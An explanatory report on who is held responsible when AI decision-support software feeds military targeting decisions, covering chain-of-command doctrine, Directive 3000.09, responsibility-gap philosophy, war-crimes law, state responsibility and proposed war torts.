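# Accountability for AI-assisted military decisions: doctrine, rules of engagement and interface design

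## How armed forces assign responsibility, and where AI enters

Armed forces are hierarchies in which particular people can order violence and must answer to a superior for how they use that power. Many forces now also use software that sorts intelligence, picks out possible targets and suggests ways to strike them. Software has no rank and cannot be court-martialled, so military rules still assign the decision to a person. How well that works depends on who commands whom, what a commander may delegate, and which written instructions bind the people involved, all arrangements much older than the software.

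### Responsibility, accountability and liability

In everyday English, "responsibility" can also mean accountability or liability, but the three need separate names. For example, a lieutenant colonel may command an artillery battalion that must check every target against a list of protected sites before firing. She is responsible for ensuring that the check happens, a duty that comes with her post and exists before anyone fires. If a clerk skips the check and the battalion hits a clinic, she is accountable, which means that she must explain the failure to her superiors and the army may remove her from command, even without proof of a crime. Liability means legal exposure to punishment or to paying compensation. It is narrower, so she can easily be accountable without being liable. A prosecutor would have to prove an offence, for instance that she knew the building was a clinic and ordered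 the fire anyway, and any compensation would probably come from the state and not from her.

Military texts often do not distinguish between these words. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0*, the 2019 manual on command, calls commanders "legally and ethically responsible" for their subordinates' failures, a phrase that could cover all three ideas.

### The chain of command, and what a commander can delegate

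NDU Press (2017), the publisher of the US National Defense University, describes a chain of command in which each link is a person, from the President through layers of appointed commanders to the most junior soldiers, sailors and airmen. The US Army states explicitly that individuals command, not organisations or headquarters.

No commander can make every decision, so commanders delegate. A lieutenant colonel might let her captains approve certain kinds of fire mission without calling her. She gives them authority, the power to decide, but in the Army's words, "delegation does not absolve commanders of their responsibility to the higher echelon commander." Small Wars Journal's *Commandership* applies the same rule to accountability, which it describes as the means by which the nation and the army enforce responsibility.

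One sentence in the Army manual looks contradictory at first. Subordinates are accountable to their commanders for how they use delegated authority, yet commanders remain "solely responsible and accountable" for what those subordinates do with it. The sentence makes sense as a description of two separate links. The captain answers to the lieutenant colonel, and the lieutenant colonel answers to the brigade for everything, the captain's choices included. She cannot send the brigade commander down the corridor to ask the captain instead. (Criminal law works differently. The captain is liable for his own crimes, and she becomes liable for them only under the doctrine of command responsibility, if she knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them.)

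This arrangement is demanding for commanders because the Army also wants juniors to act without waiting for permission. Under its approach, called mission command, commanders state the purpose of an operation and leave the method to the people carrying it out. Subordinates have a duty to use their initiative when orders no longer fit the situation. Commanders therefore routinely answer for decisions they never saw. This is tolerable because they have trained these people and watched them work, and can question them. The Army itself reasons that because commanders stay responsible, they must check on their subordinates.

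### The layers of instruction

Several layers of written instruction lie between a treaty and a soldier's decision to fire. They differ in who writes them and how binding they are. The table gives a simplified version of the American pattern; other forces divide the work differently.

| Layer | Who writes it | Whom it binds | What breaking it can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | States, through treaties and custom; national legislatures | The state and everyone in its forces | Prosecution, up to war crimes charges; claims against the state |
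| Policy directive | The defence ministry's leadership | The ministry's own offices, commands and officials | Loss of approval for a programme; discipline; seldom a criminal penalty of its own |
| Doctrine | Staff officers, with a senior officer's signature | Commanders, who may depart from it when circumstances justify that | Hard questions afterwards; evidence of poor judgment |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Service schools and units | The people doing the task | Retraining or reprimand; a charge of dereliction in serious cases |
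| Rules of engagement | Political leaders and senior commanders | Everyone in the operation | Prosecution for disobeying an order |
| Orders | Any superior with the authority | The subordinates who receive them | The same, unless the order was plainly unlawful |

The law of armed conflict, which sits above doctrine and rules of engagement, is old and general and contains little about software. It obliges attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to hold back where the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain, and to take feasible precautions. Legal experts told CNN in May 2026 that speed was raising new questions about when a human must step in. CNN reported that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but otherwise sets no explicit limits on where AI may enter the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a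 target to striking it.

Policy directives fill some of that space. The best-known is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. A deputy secretary of defense approved it, and it applies to the whole department. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires the armed services to write doctrine, procedures and training for each system, and operators to follow the applicable rules of engagement.

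A directive is easier to change than a law. ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an advocacy letter to the two congressional armed services committees, objects that the department can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote, and that the directive's central phrase has no definition. Soon afterward, on June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, as DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill that would write the 2023 policy into statute. A separate bill, described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), would go further and require commanders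 to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years.

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025), a lead agent, such as one of the services or a regional command, drafts a doctrine publication. The services, the commands, the Joint Staff and the National Guard Bureau can vote on disputed points, and a senior officer on the Joint Staff signs the result. The notional timetable for a revision is 300 days. Joint doctrine also rests on capabilities that already exist, so it is slow to cover tools that suppliers update every few months. A short "joint doctrine note" can provide interim guidance, but it is neither authoritative nor approved doctrine, so a commander who wants guidance on a new system may find only a non-binding text.

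Procedures are the detailed steps for a specific task, down to how a unit sets up its map displays. Orders assign tasks day to day and are the usual means of delegating authority. Rules of engagement, which are similar to orders in practice, specify when, against whom and on whose authority troops may use force.

When one layer leaves a gap, the next layer has to deal with it. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes such a case. Australia's defence ministry published principles for AI in March 2026, but the doctrine that should turn them into a standard for commanders was still under review, and units had no standard procedure for AI-derived targets. The article recommends that units start drafting their own procedures, because otherwise each officer will improvise one while on duty.

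### What decision support software does

A decision support system sorts data and proposes options or targets for a person to act on. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s, when programmers built them from intricate decision trees. Developers now train them on large amounts of data instead, so nobody has written down the rules that would explain a given output.

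*AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives a worked example. Analysts ask the system to find and prioritise targets in an area. It combines intercepted enemy communications, satellite images of concealed vehicles and social media posts by nearby civilians, and returns a ranked list with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. The analyst then learns that the target is about to move and asks for options that use only aircraft already overhead. The system suggests a munition with a larger blast radius and revises the harm estimate. The commander and a military lawyer weigh the expected harm against the chance that the target escapes.

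People make choices at each stage of that example, but only from the options the software presents. They never discuss a vehicle that the system missed or ranked fortieth. Rosen and Anderson-Samways's main criticism is that the system has already shaped the decision before a human becomes involved.

The example also mixes several kinds of tool that the word "AI" hides, and they are not equally easy to check.

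- **Image detection** marks tanks, aircraft or people in pictures and video. An analyst can look at the same picture and disagree.
- **Data fusion** joins many sources into one account. Palantir's MetaConstellation, for example, draws on satellites, radar, acoustic detectors, ship-tracking signals and social media. Checking its product means going back to the separate feeds, some of which the operator may have no clearance or time to open.
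- **Ranking** puts candidates in order of priority. A photograph cannot settle whether a target belongs third or thirtieth, because the order depends on weights that somebody chose or that training produced.
- **Language models** write summaries and answer questions in plain English. A fluent summary can misreport its sources, and the reader finds out only by reading them.

Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another, and that researchers and officials should name the system they mean. That is good advice, but products can combine several types. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform in US military use, reportedly includes Anthropic's language model Claude. When one platform chains several tools together, a detection error can affect the ranking and then the summary, while the officer sees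 one tidy recommendation.

The purpose of the software's output matters as well as how the software produces it. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) distinguishes between descriptive uses, which organise and present data, predictive uses, which estimate what may happen, and prescriptive uses, which recommend a course of action. A map of known enemy positions leaves the officer more to decide than a recommendation to strike one of them with a particular bomb.

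### Where support ends and a weapon begins

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group means, for example, a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than every tank of a given model. Decision support software only produces a proposal, often called a nomination, which has no effect until a person acts on it.

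The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that decision support falls outside it. However, its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that cue potential targets to operators or prioritise targets already selected. The directive could therefore cover software built into a weapon but not similar software used at headquarters, although both may affect the person choosing in much the same way. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the department's definitions rather than replacing them. In June 2026, House lawmakers instead described the software by its influence. Their draft, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, calls for guidelines on AI systems meant to "support, recommend,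 or materially influence" decisions about force.

### In the loop, on the loop

Officials usually describe the human role using the image of a loop. In Bode's account, a human *in the loop* must authorise the use of force, either by considering a specific target or by choosing from a list. A human *on the loop* supervises a system that can detect and fire by itself, and may have only a short time to veto. Defences against incoming missiles often work this way, because an attack can arrive faster than anyone could approve each shot. If no human has either role, the system is *off the loop* and is a fully autonomous weapon.

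Decision support keeps a human in the loop by definition, and American leaders emphasize this. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions", and commanders in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* distinguished AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. The distinction is real, but it describes who gives final approval, not how much that person understood. Bode warns that a human added at the end of the process can be ornamental. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports similar testimony to Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

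### A named person and an output they did not produce

If the lieutenant colonel were back in her post and acting on a machine's nomination instead of the clerk's list, she would still be responsible under every rule above. But she would not have produced the output she was acting on, and she might have no means of checking it. The Cove's article describes such a case. At 0247 a recommendation arrives from a coalition partner's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. Partner analysts whom the commander has never met have spent sixteen hours building the picture of the target's movements. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal officer has thirty of those seconds to give advice.

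Commanders have always acted on other people's work, but an analyst down the corridor can explain a doubt and belongs to a chain of people who answer for their part. A score of 0.94 gives the commander much less to question, and people under pressure tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, a habit known as automation bias. If the commander could not have known better, it may be unfair to hold her accountable, and there may be nobody else who could fairly be held accountable. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The Cove's article proposes five questions for the legal officer to ask before a strike. The first is whether the target is lawful on evidence the unit holds independently of the AI. At 0247, with the partner's sixteen hours of work behind the screen, quite possibly nobody in the room could answer it.

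## When a person can fairly be held accountable

An army can make the lieutenant colonel answer for a strike by giving her the post, but most theories of moral responsibility hold that it is fair to blame her only if she had control over what happened and knew, or could have found out, what she was doing. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, the 2004 article that gave the problem its name, holds that a person is responsible only if he knows the particular facts surrounding his action, can decide freely and has suitable alternatives to choose from.

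Suppose software nominates a building as an enemy command post, with a confidence score of 0.94. A lieutenant colonel approves the strike, and the building turns out to be a school. She seems to meet the control condition easily, because she could have prevented the strike by refusing. But she controlled only the approval, not which buildings the software examined or how it scored them. Refusing may also have been harder than approving, for instance if her superiors wanted reasons for every rejection but not for approvals.

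The knowledge condition is more difficult. She did not know that the building was a school, but ignorance excuses people only when it is not their own fault. She is to blame for not looking if she had two hours and could have opened the satellite image with one click, but she has a much better excuse if she had ninety seconds and the evidence was on a partner's network. She might also know that one in ten of the tool's nominations last month was wrong but have no way to tell whether this was one of them. Philosophers disagree about whether knowing the error rate is enough to make her responsible for the error.

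### The responsibility-gap argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. A manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it accordingly accepts responsibility for the results. If a man burns down his house with a candle, that is his fault. If the candle explodes, people blame the manufacturer, because no candle user expects an explosion. The argument that learning machines break this arrangement runs roughly as follows:

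1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned. Its knowledge is spread across a large set of numerical weights, and engineers can only feed it test cases and watch the output.
3. Some machines also keep learning while in use, by trial and error. Their mistakes are part of how they learn, so a more careful programmer could not have removed them all.
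4. Some harms will therefore occur over which neither the manufacturer nor the operator had enough control.
5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

If all five steps hold, responsibility gaps will become more common as the machines spread.

The third step applies poorly to a targeting model that changes only when its supplier issues an update. But the argument doesn't depend on that step, as another of Matthias's examples shows. A program diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images in rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. An expert could catch its errors by checking every diagnosis, but the clinic uses the program because it has no expert. Targeting software creates a similar difficulty, since a headquarters with enough analysts to redo every nomination would have much less use for the software.

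In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches a related conclusion, that it would be unethical to use autonomous weapons because nobody could justly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. Sparrow holds that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, because we owe even our enemies that much respect. The article imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. Sparrow argues that the programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer that the system might attack the wrong targets, and that a system that learns may do things they could not foresee. The commander is not responsible if the machine really chose the target. The machine cannot be responsible either, because responsibility implies that punishment would make sense, and a machine cannot suffer in the way that punishment requires.

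Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier makes enough of his own decisions that the adult who sent him does not control what he does, but he understands too little to bear full responsibility.

Sparrow accepts that human approval of each attack avoids the dilemma in the short to medium term, but adds the case of a fighter pilot whose software interprets radar data and displays other aircraft as friendly or hostile. The pilot fires at an aircraft wrongly displayed as hostile. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible, and leaves the question open. The argument about commanders is weaker in this case, because it depends on the machine making its own choice, and software that labels aircraft or ranks buildings does not choose to attack anything. The problem of knowledge remains, because the pilot made the decision using information that the pilot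 had no way to check.

### Four gaps rather than one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps and argue that this debate had concentrated on blame and neglected other meanings of responsibility.

A *culpability gap* exists when something has gone wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Matthias and Sparrow were concerned with this gap. A *moral accountability gap* exists when people cannot explain their own decisions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software. A *public accountability gap* exists when officials cannot explain their decisions to a court, a parliament or the public, often because programmers and contractors made the important choices and few outsiders can inspect their work. An *active responsibility gap* arises before any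 harm, when people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm or cannot carry it out. The article gives the example of soldiers who know the law but may still use a new weapon illegally because their training was poor or their superiors pressured them.

These gaps can occur separately. If an analyst saw children on the video of the school and said nothing, the analyst can be blamed, but the defence ministry may still be unable to explain to parliament why the software picked that building. In another case, complete records might allow the ministry to explain every step and show that everybody acted reasonably, which would leave nobody to blame.

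Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that the culpability gap is older than learning machines. Large bureaucracies have long caused harm through many small contributions, none blameworthy alone. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. AI involves more people, some of them at companies, and makes it harder to see what each one did.

### Accepting the risk, choosing to deploy and taking the gamble

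Armed forces tend to prefer the reply that commanders accept the risk. An artillery officer knows that some shells land off target, and we hold her responsible when they do. Sparrow accepts this reasoning for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but objects that the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less control the commander has over the actions she must answer for.

That objection has less force against decision support, because the lieutenant colonel approves each target herself. If she knows that one nomination in ten is wrong and has time to check but does not, it is fair to blame her, because she has accepted a risk to other people's lives. This argument fails if nobody has told her the error rate, or if the rate comes from tests in a different kind of terrain. It also fails if somebody else accepted the risk before she was involved. Chris Jenks, a law professor writing in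 the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* in 2022, points out that designers and officials build a tolerance for risk into a system before it reaches the commander, who may not share it. If an office in the capital decided that a score of 0.90 was enough to put a building on the list, that office shares responsibility for false nominations.

A broader reply is that human beings always chose to deploy the system, which is true and in many cases enough to hold someone accountable. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate on lethal autonomous weapons, separates easy cases from hard ones. If a programmer deliberately makes a weapon target civilians, or an operator uses it for an unlawful attack, the machine is only a tool and there is no responsibility gap. In the hard cases, nobody caused the harm intentionally or carelessly. The decision to deploy does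 not settle these cases, because a person can choose to use something without being to blame for everything that follows. An airline captain chooses to take off, but we do not blame her for a crash caused by a faulty altimeter that had passed every inspection.

Another way to handle the hard cases is to tolerate them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of this view by Simpson and Müller, who note that bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being culpable. Society accepts this if engineers have made failure as rare as is technically feasible and kept the risk to each person low. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas the dispute about AI is largely over what reasonable care means. They are right, though that could change as armed forces gain experience with particular systems. The bridge comparison also leaves out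 the enemy, who will try to make the software fail.

Some philosophers propose a "moral gambit", in which designers, developers and commanders learn as much as they can about a system, accept that it may still do something nobody predicted, and agree beforehand to bear the moral responsibility if it does. The agreement must be voluntary and informed. In a related proposal, a senior official accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do as a condition of holding a prestigious office.

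The gambit does identify a person who expects to take the blame and so has a reason to ask hard questions before the system enters service. But it fits poorly with military life, because officers use the systems their superiors give them, and consent under orders is not very voluntary. Its proponents also limit it to non-lethal autonomous weapons, so it would not apply to the school strike. Critics add that the promise may carry little risk for the person who makes it. After a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon called it a tragic mistake and punished nobody. If institutions enforced the promise strictly, officials might become so cautious that they rejected systems that would have saved lives.

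Part of the disagreement is about what blame is for. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon trace it to an older dispute about "reactive attitudes", feelings such as resentment and gratitude with which people respond to one another's conduct. An official who volunteered to take the blame may not satisfy the victims if responsibility depends on whether their resentment has a fitting target, but may serve quite well if responsibility is mainly a way of making people more careful.

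### Criminal intent and honest mistakes

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) asked whether the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander or the robot would end up in court if an autonomous weapon broke the law. When an AI system supports a human decision, the most obvious defendant is the officer who approved the strike. A prosecutor would have to prove both the officer's act and the officer's state of mind.

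The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, contains two especially relevant offences. One is intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects. The other is intentionally launching an attack while knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. (The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined the court, but they can prosecute their own soldiers under national law.)

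When an officer has given an order, the act is usually easier to establish than the intent. If the lieutenant colonel honestly believed that the school was a command post, she did not intend to attack civilians. Her mistake is a defence under the Rome Statute because it shows that she lacked the required intent. The mistake does not have to be reasonable, so an honest but careless belief is still a defence.

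Courts have differed over whether a defendant who suspects the truth and goes ahead anyway is guilty. In the *Katanga* case in 2008, judges at the International Criminal Court read the offence of attacking civilians as requiring direct intent. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in the 2003 *Galić* judgment, also accepted recklessness. An officer who keeps approving nominations despite knowing that many are wrong might therefore be guilty under the *Galić* reading but not under the *Katanga* one.

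Kevin Jon Heller and Marta Bo, specialists in international criminal law, disagree about how much this matters. In a 2023 article, Heller defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they create an accountability gap. A soldier who attacks a vehicle he genuinely believes to be an enemy tank commits no war crime if it turns out to be civilian. Nor does a soldier whose normally reliable missile malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller argues that because the law already leaves such deaths unpunished, gaps created by autonomous weapons should worry us only if they are "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". He expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than people do, which would make the overall gap smaller.

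Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that humans and machines cannot be cleanly compared. Armed forces mostly combine the two, and the errors of one contribute to the errors of the other. People label the training data and choose the target profiles, and the software influences what other people decide. There are also few statistics on how often human targeteers are wrong, and a machine's accuracy on a test sample may not carry over to a new battlefield.

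Bo also rejects the idea that the existing gap is inevitable, and quotes research by Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how responsibility is lost in a targeting process. The person estimating casualties feels pressure from the commander to give a low figure, the commander relies on the estimate, and afterwards each can blame the intelligence. Calling the result a "mistake" can hide a failure that the organisation repeats. Bo expects the law to move towards punishing people who fail to supervise or who knowingly take foreseeable risks, although proving what caused a harm may be impossible when nobody can reconstruct how the software reached its output.

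Heller's argument is stronger under current law. An honest mistake is not a war crime, whether an analyst or software causes it. However, Bo's point about repetition is stronger than the one about comparison. An army can learn little about the next soldier from one soldier's misidentification of a tank, but a model that mistakes schools for command posts will probably do it again wherever the data look similar. After the first few errors, the people running the system can no longer claim to be surprised. If criminal law punished recklessness, prosecutors could charge them, but might also charge the operators nearest to the strike. Bo notes that investigators of air accidents kept blaming pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying, a pattern Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. By 2025, Bo had found no prosecution for war crimes committed with autonomous weapons or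 AI targeting systems, so nobody yet knows how courts will rule.

### Command responsibility when the subordinate is a machine

To convict a commander under the doctrine of command responsibility, the prosecution must show that one of her subordinates committed a crime, that she had effective control over that subordinate, that she knew or should have known of the crime, and that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

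The doctrine of command responsibility fits software badly. Software cannot form an intent, so it cannot commit the crime for which the commander is supposed to answer. The commander can switch it off, but she cannot punish it or send it for trial. She may also learn from complaints or a sergeant's record that he beats prisoners, whereas a model that has worked well for months may fail because the enemy has started using a new kind of camouflage, which she could not have foreseen from the model's record.

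Command responsibility may not apply even when a human subordinate handles the software's output. An analyst who passes on a false target nomination in good faith has made a mistake, not committed a crime, so there is still no offence for the commander to answer for. If the analyst knew that the building was a school, command responsibility applies as usual.

The case for holding a commander liable is clearest when she has had a warning. In the Lieber Institute article's example, a human pilot and an AI-enabled aircraft each mistake a school for an enemy command post. Their commander learns of both errors but sends both out again, and they keep hitting the wrong buildings. Jenks argues that the commander becomes criminally liable once further violations were reasonably foreseeable and she could have stepped in. That seems morally right, but for the AI aircraft it might be simpler to charge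 her for her own decision to keep using it than to treat it as a subordinate.

Foreseeability is much harder to judge before a system's first error. In the document supporting its proposed ethical principles for AI, the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, assumed that a commander's decision to use a system would be voluntary, intentional and informed. Jenks doubts that every commander can be informed in any useful sense, and describes a weapon that adds to its list of targets while in flight and may learn the wrong lesson from an enemy ruse. Some unpredictability may even be deliberate, because a predictable force is easier to counter. Jenks raises the possibility that the officials who tested and bought the system could also be held criminally liable, if they should have foreseen the failure and could have prevented it.

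### The reasonable commander

The law of armed conflict does not expect commanders to be right every time. It judges them by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time, and later discoveries do not count against them. The classic case is that of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whose troops devastated northern Norway in 1944 as they retreated from a Soviet advance that he expected to follow them. It did not. A US military tribunal at Nuremberg found that the destruction had been unnecessary, but acquitted him on that charge because he had honestly judged it necessary on the facts as they appeared to him. (The tribunal convicted him of other crimes.)

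*Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study for the Danish defence authorities, applies the standard to decision support. It quotes the test from the *Galić* judgment, which is whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", would have expected excessive civilian casualties. A machine's target nomination is part of that information. Like relying on a drone feed or a human analyst, using it is not unreasonable in itself.

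Trabucco and Larsen argue that a commander must stop relying on a system as soon as she has reasonable doubt about its reliability, even if higher headquarters has ordered its use. They are also sceptical of very brief checks. Reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that marks individuals as suspected militants, described personnel spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. A reasonable commander would learn almost nothing from such a check about whether the man was a fighter.

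AI may also raise the standard, because people may expect more certainty from a commander as the tools become more accurate. She might respond by having her staff check everything twice, which takes time, or by trusting the software too much. Trabucco and Larsen recommend telling Danish commanders how a system was trained and tested and what its risks are, so that they can meet the standard. This is sensible, although a test report read in peacetime may be of limited help when a commander has ninety seconds to decide.

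The study is less convincing on criminal law. It says that an Israeli commander could not escape culpability by blaming a recommendation from Gospel, a system that proposes buildings as targets, because people at several levels authorise each strike. Authorisation shows who made the decision, but a war crimes prosecutor would still have to prove that one of them intended to hit civilians.

### State responsibility and war torts

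A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under international law, a claimant has to show that the conduct is attributable to the state and that it broke one of the state's international obligations. Attribution is easy to show for armed forces, because the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything that members of its forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The claimant does not have to identify the officer who made the fatal error. If the army failed to take feasible precautions before the school strike, the state has broken the law, whether the failure was in a headquarters or in a software test.

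This route leads to payment less often than one might expect. A claimant still has to prove a breach, and the evidence is usually classified and held by the state that carried out the strike. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake of fact is a breach at all. Normally one state brings the claim against another, and international courts can hear it only if both states have consented. Immunity generally keeps victims from suing a foreign state in their own courts over its military operations. If the attack was lawful, for instance because civilians died near a genuine military target and their deaths were not excessive, there is no breach and the state owes the victims nothing.

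The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof calls this a "built-in accountability gap" in a 2022 article that Bo cites. Crootof proposes an international system of "war torts", named after the branch of civil law that deals with compensation for harm. States would pay for civilian harm they cause in armed conflict, whether or not the attack was lawful. The families of the children in the school would need to show that the strike caused their loss and which state carried it out, but not that the lieutenant colonel was careless or what went wrong inside the model.

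War torts would suit AI well because they avoid the questions about intent and foreseeability that software makes so hard to answer. They would also put the cost on the state, which chooses the systems and can pay for better testing. But no such system of compensation exists, and the states that carry out the most strikes would lose the most by agreeing to one. Rich states might also come to treat compensation as a fee for killing civilians. And payment would not satisfy Sparrow, who thinks grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. War torts would work best alongside criminal law and discipline, since they compensate victims without deciding whether anyone deserves blame.

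The table compares the legal and disciplinary routes as they would apply to a strike like the one on the school.

| Route | What the accuser must prove | Against whom | What AI makes harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution for a war crime | An unlawful attack, and the intent or knowledge that the offence requires | The person who ordered or carried out the attack | Showing intent when the officer believed a false nomination |
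| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime, effective control, actual or expected knowledge, and failure to prevent or punish | The commander | Finding an underlying crime, and showing that the commander should have foreseen the failure |
| Discipline or removal from command | Conduct below the standard that the force expects of a reasonable officer | Anyone in the chain of command | Deciding how much checking was reasonable in the time available |
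| State responsibility | Conduct attributable to the state, and a breach of international law | The state | Obtaining the technical evidence, and separating a breach from a reasonable mistake |
| War torts (proposed) | Civilian harm, and that the state's military action caused it | The state | Little about fault; identifying the state may be difficult when allies share data and software |

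## Directives and doctrine: who is named as responsible

Directives and doctrine set out what particular people must do before anyone fires, while courts, disciplinary boards and compensation claims become relevant only after a strike has harmed someone.

A written standard makes someone responsible for a task when it assigns that task to a specific post. An investigator can check almost nothing against an instruction that commanders should bear civilian harm in mind. An investigator can much more easily check compliance with an instruction that the battalion commander will confirm, before each fire mission, that the list of protected sites is less than a day old. If the list turns out to be three days old, the investigator knows whom to question and what to ask. Most standards for military AI are more specific than the first instruction but less specific than the second, and some do not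 cover the software a battalion commander uses.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires, and of whom

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, and the Department of Defense reissued it in January 2023. The new version is meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", or attacks on people or things nobody intended to hit, according to the department's press release, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*. The directive therefore mainly sets out a procedure for designing, testing and approving weapons, with a shorter passage on the people who use them. The table lists the main duties it assigns, drawing on the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

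| Who holds the duty | When | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| Designers (the central sentence names no post) | During development | Allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment; make the interface "readily understandable to trained operators" |
| Testers | Before fielding, and again if the system's operating state changes | Show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts |
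| Under secretary for policy, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, under secretary for research and engineering | Before formal development | Approve or reject the weapon, if it needs senior review |
| Under secretary for policy, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Before fielding | Approve or reject it a second time |
| Deputy secretary of defense | In "urgent military need" | Decide whether to waive the senior review |
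| People who authorise, direct or operate the weapon | In use | Act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement |

The directive's best-known phrase, in the first row, is that weapons "will be designed to allow" commanders and operators to exercise judgment. This obliges designers to make judgment possible without obliging commanders to exercise it. A commander's duty to act with appropriate care is set out in a separate sentence. A commander who fires a well-designed weapon without thinking has probably failed in that duty, but the directive provides few standards for judging her care beyond rules that already bound her.

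The duties of the senior reviewers are far more precise. After a failure, an investigator could check who gave the two approvals. But the reviewers approve a type of weapon, and they cannot know where a unit will later use it. The directive also exempts most semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defences against incoming missiles from this review.

Congress has added reporting requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 defence act requires the secretary of defense to tell the defence committees within 30 days about any change to the directive, and to explain it. The 2025 act requires a yearly report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. These requirements make it harder for a deputy secretary to skip the review quietly. But the reports go to Congress,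 so the public may never learn how the reviewers applied the standard.

The 2023 reissue changed the procedure more than the rule. Breaking Defense reported that the text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart for officials to follow and a working group to help them, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, describes the reissue as the first major policy update since 2012. In an account published by the Department of Defense, an official speaking on background called it "a clarification, not a major change." The reissue also replaced the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, one of the approving officials under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), with the vice chairman.

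### What counts as an appropriate level of judgment

Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 defines "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Arms Control Association pointed out the omission when the second version came out, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called it a missed opportunity to clear up an old ambiguity.

The omission is deliberate. In an August 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government explained that "appropriate" is "a flexible term" because no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of one weapon. The Congressional Research Service adds that human judgment over the use of force means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control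 of it.

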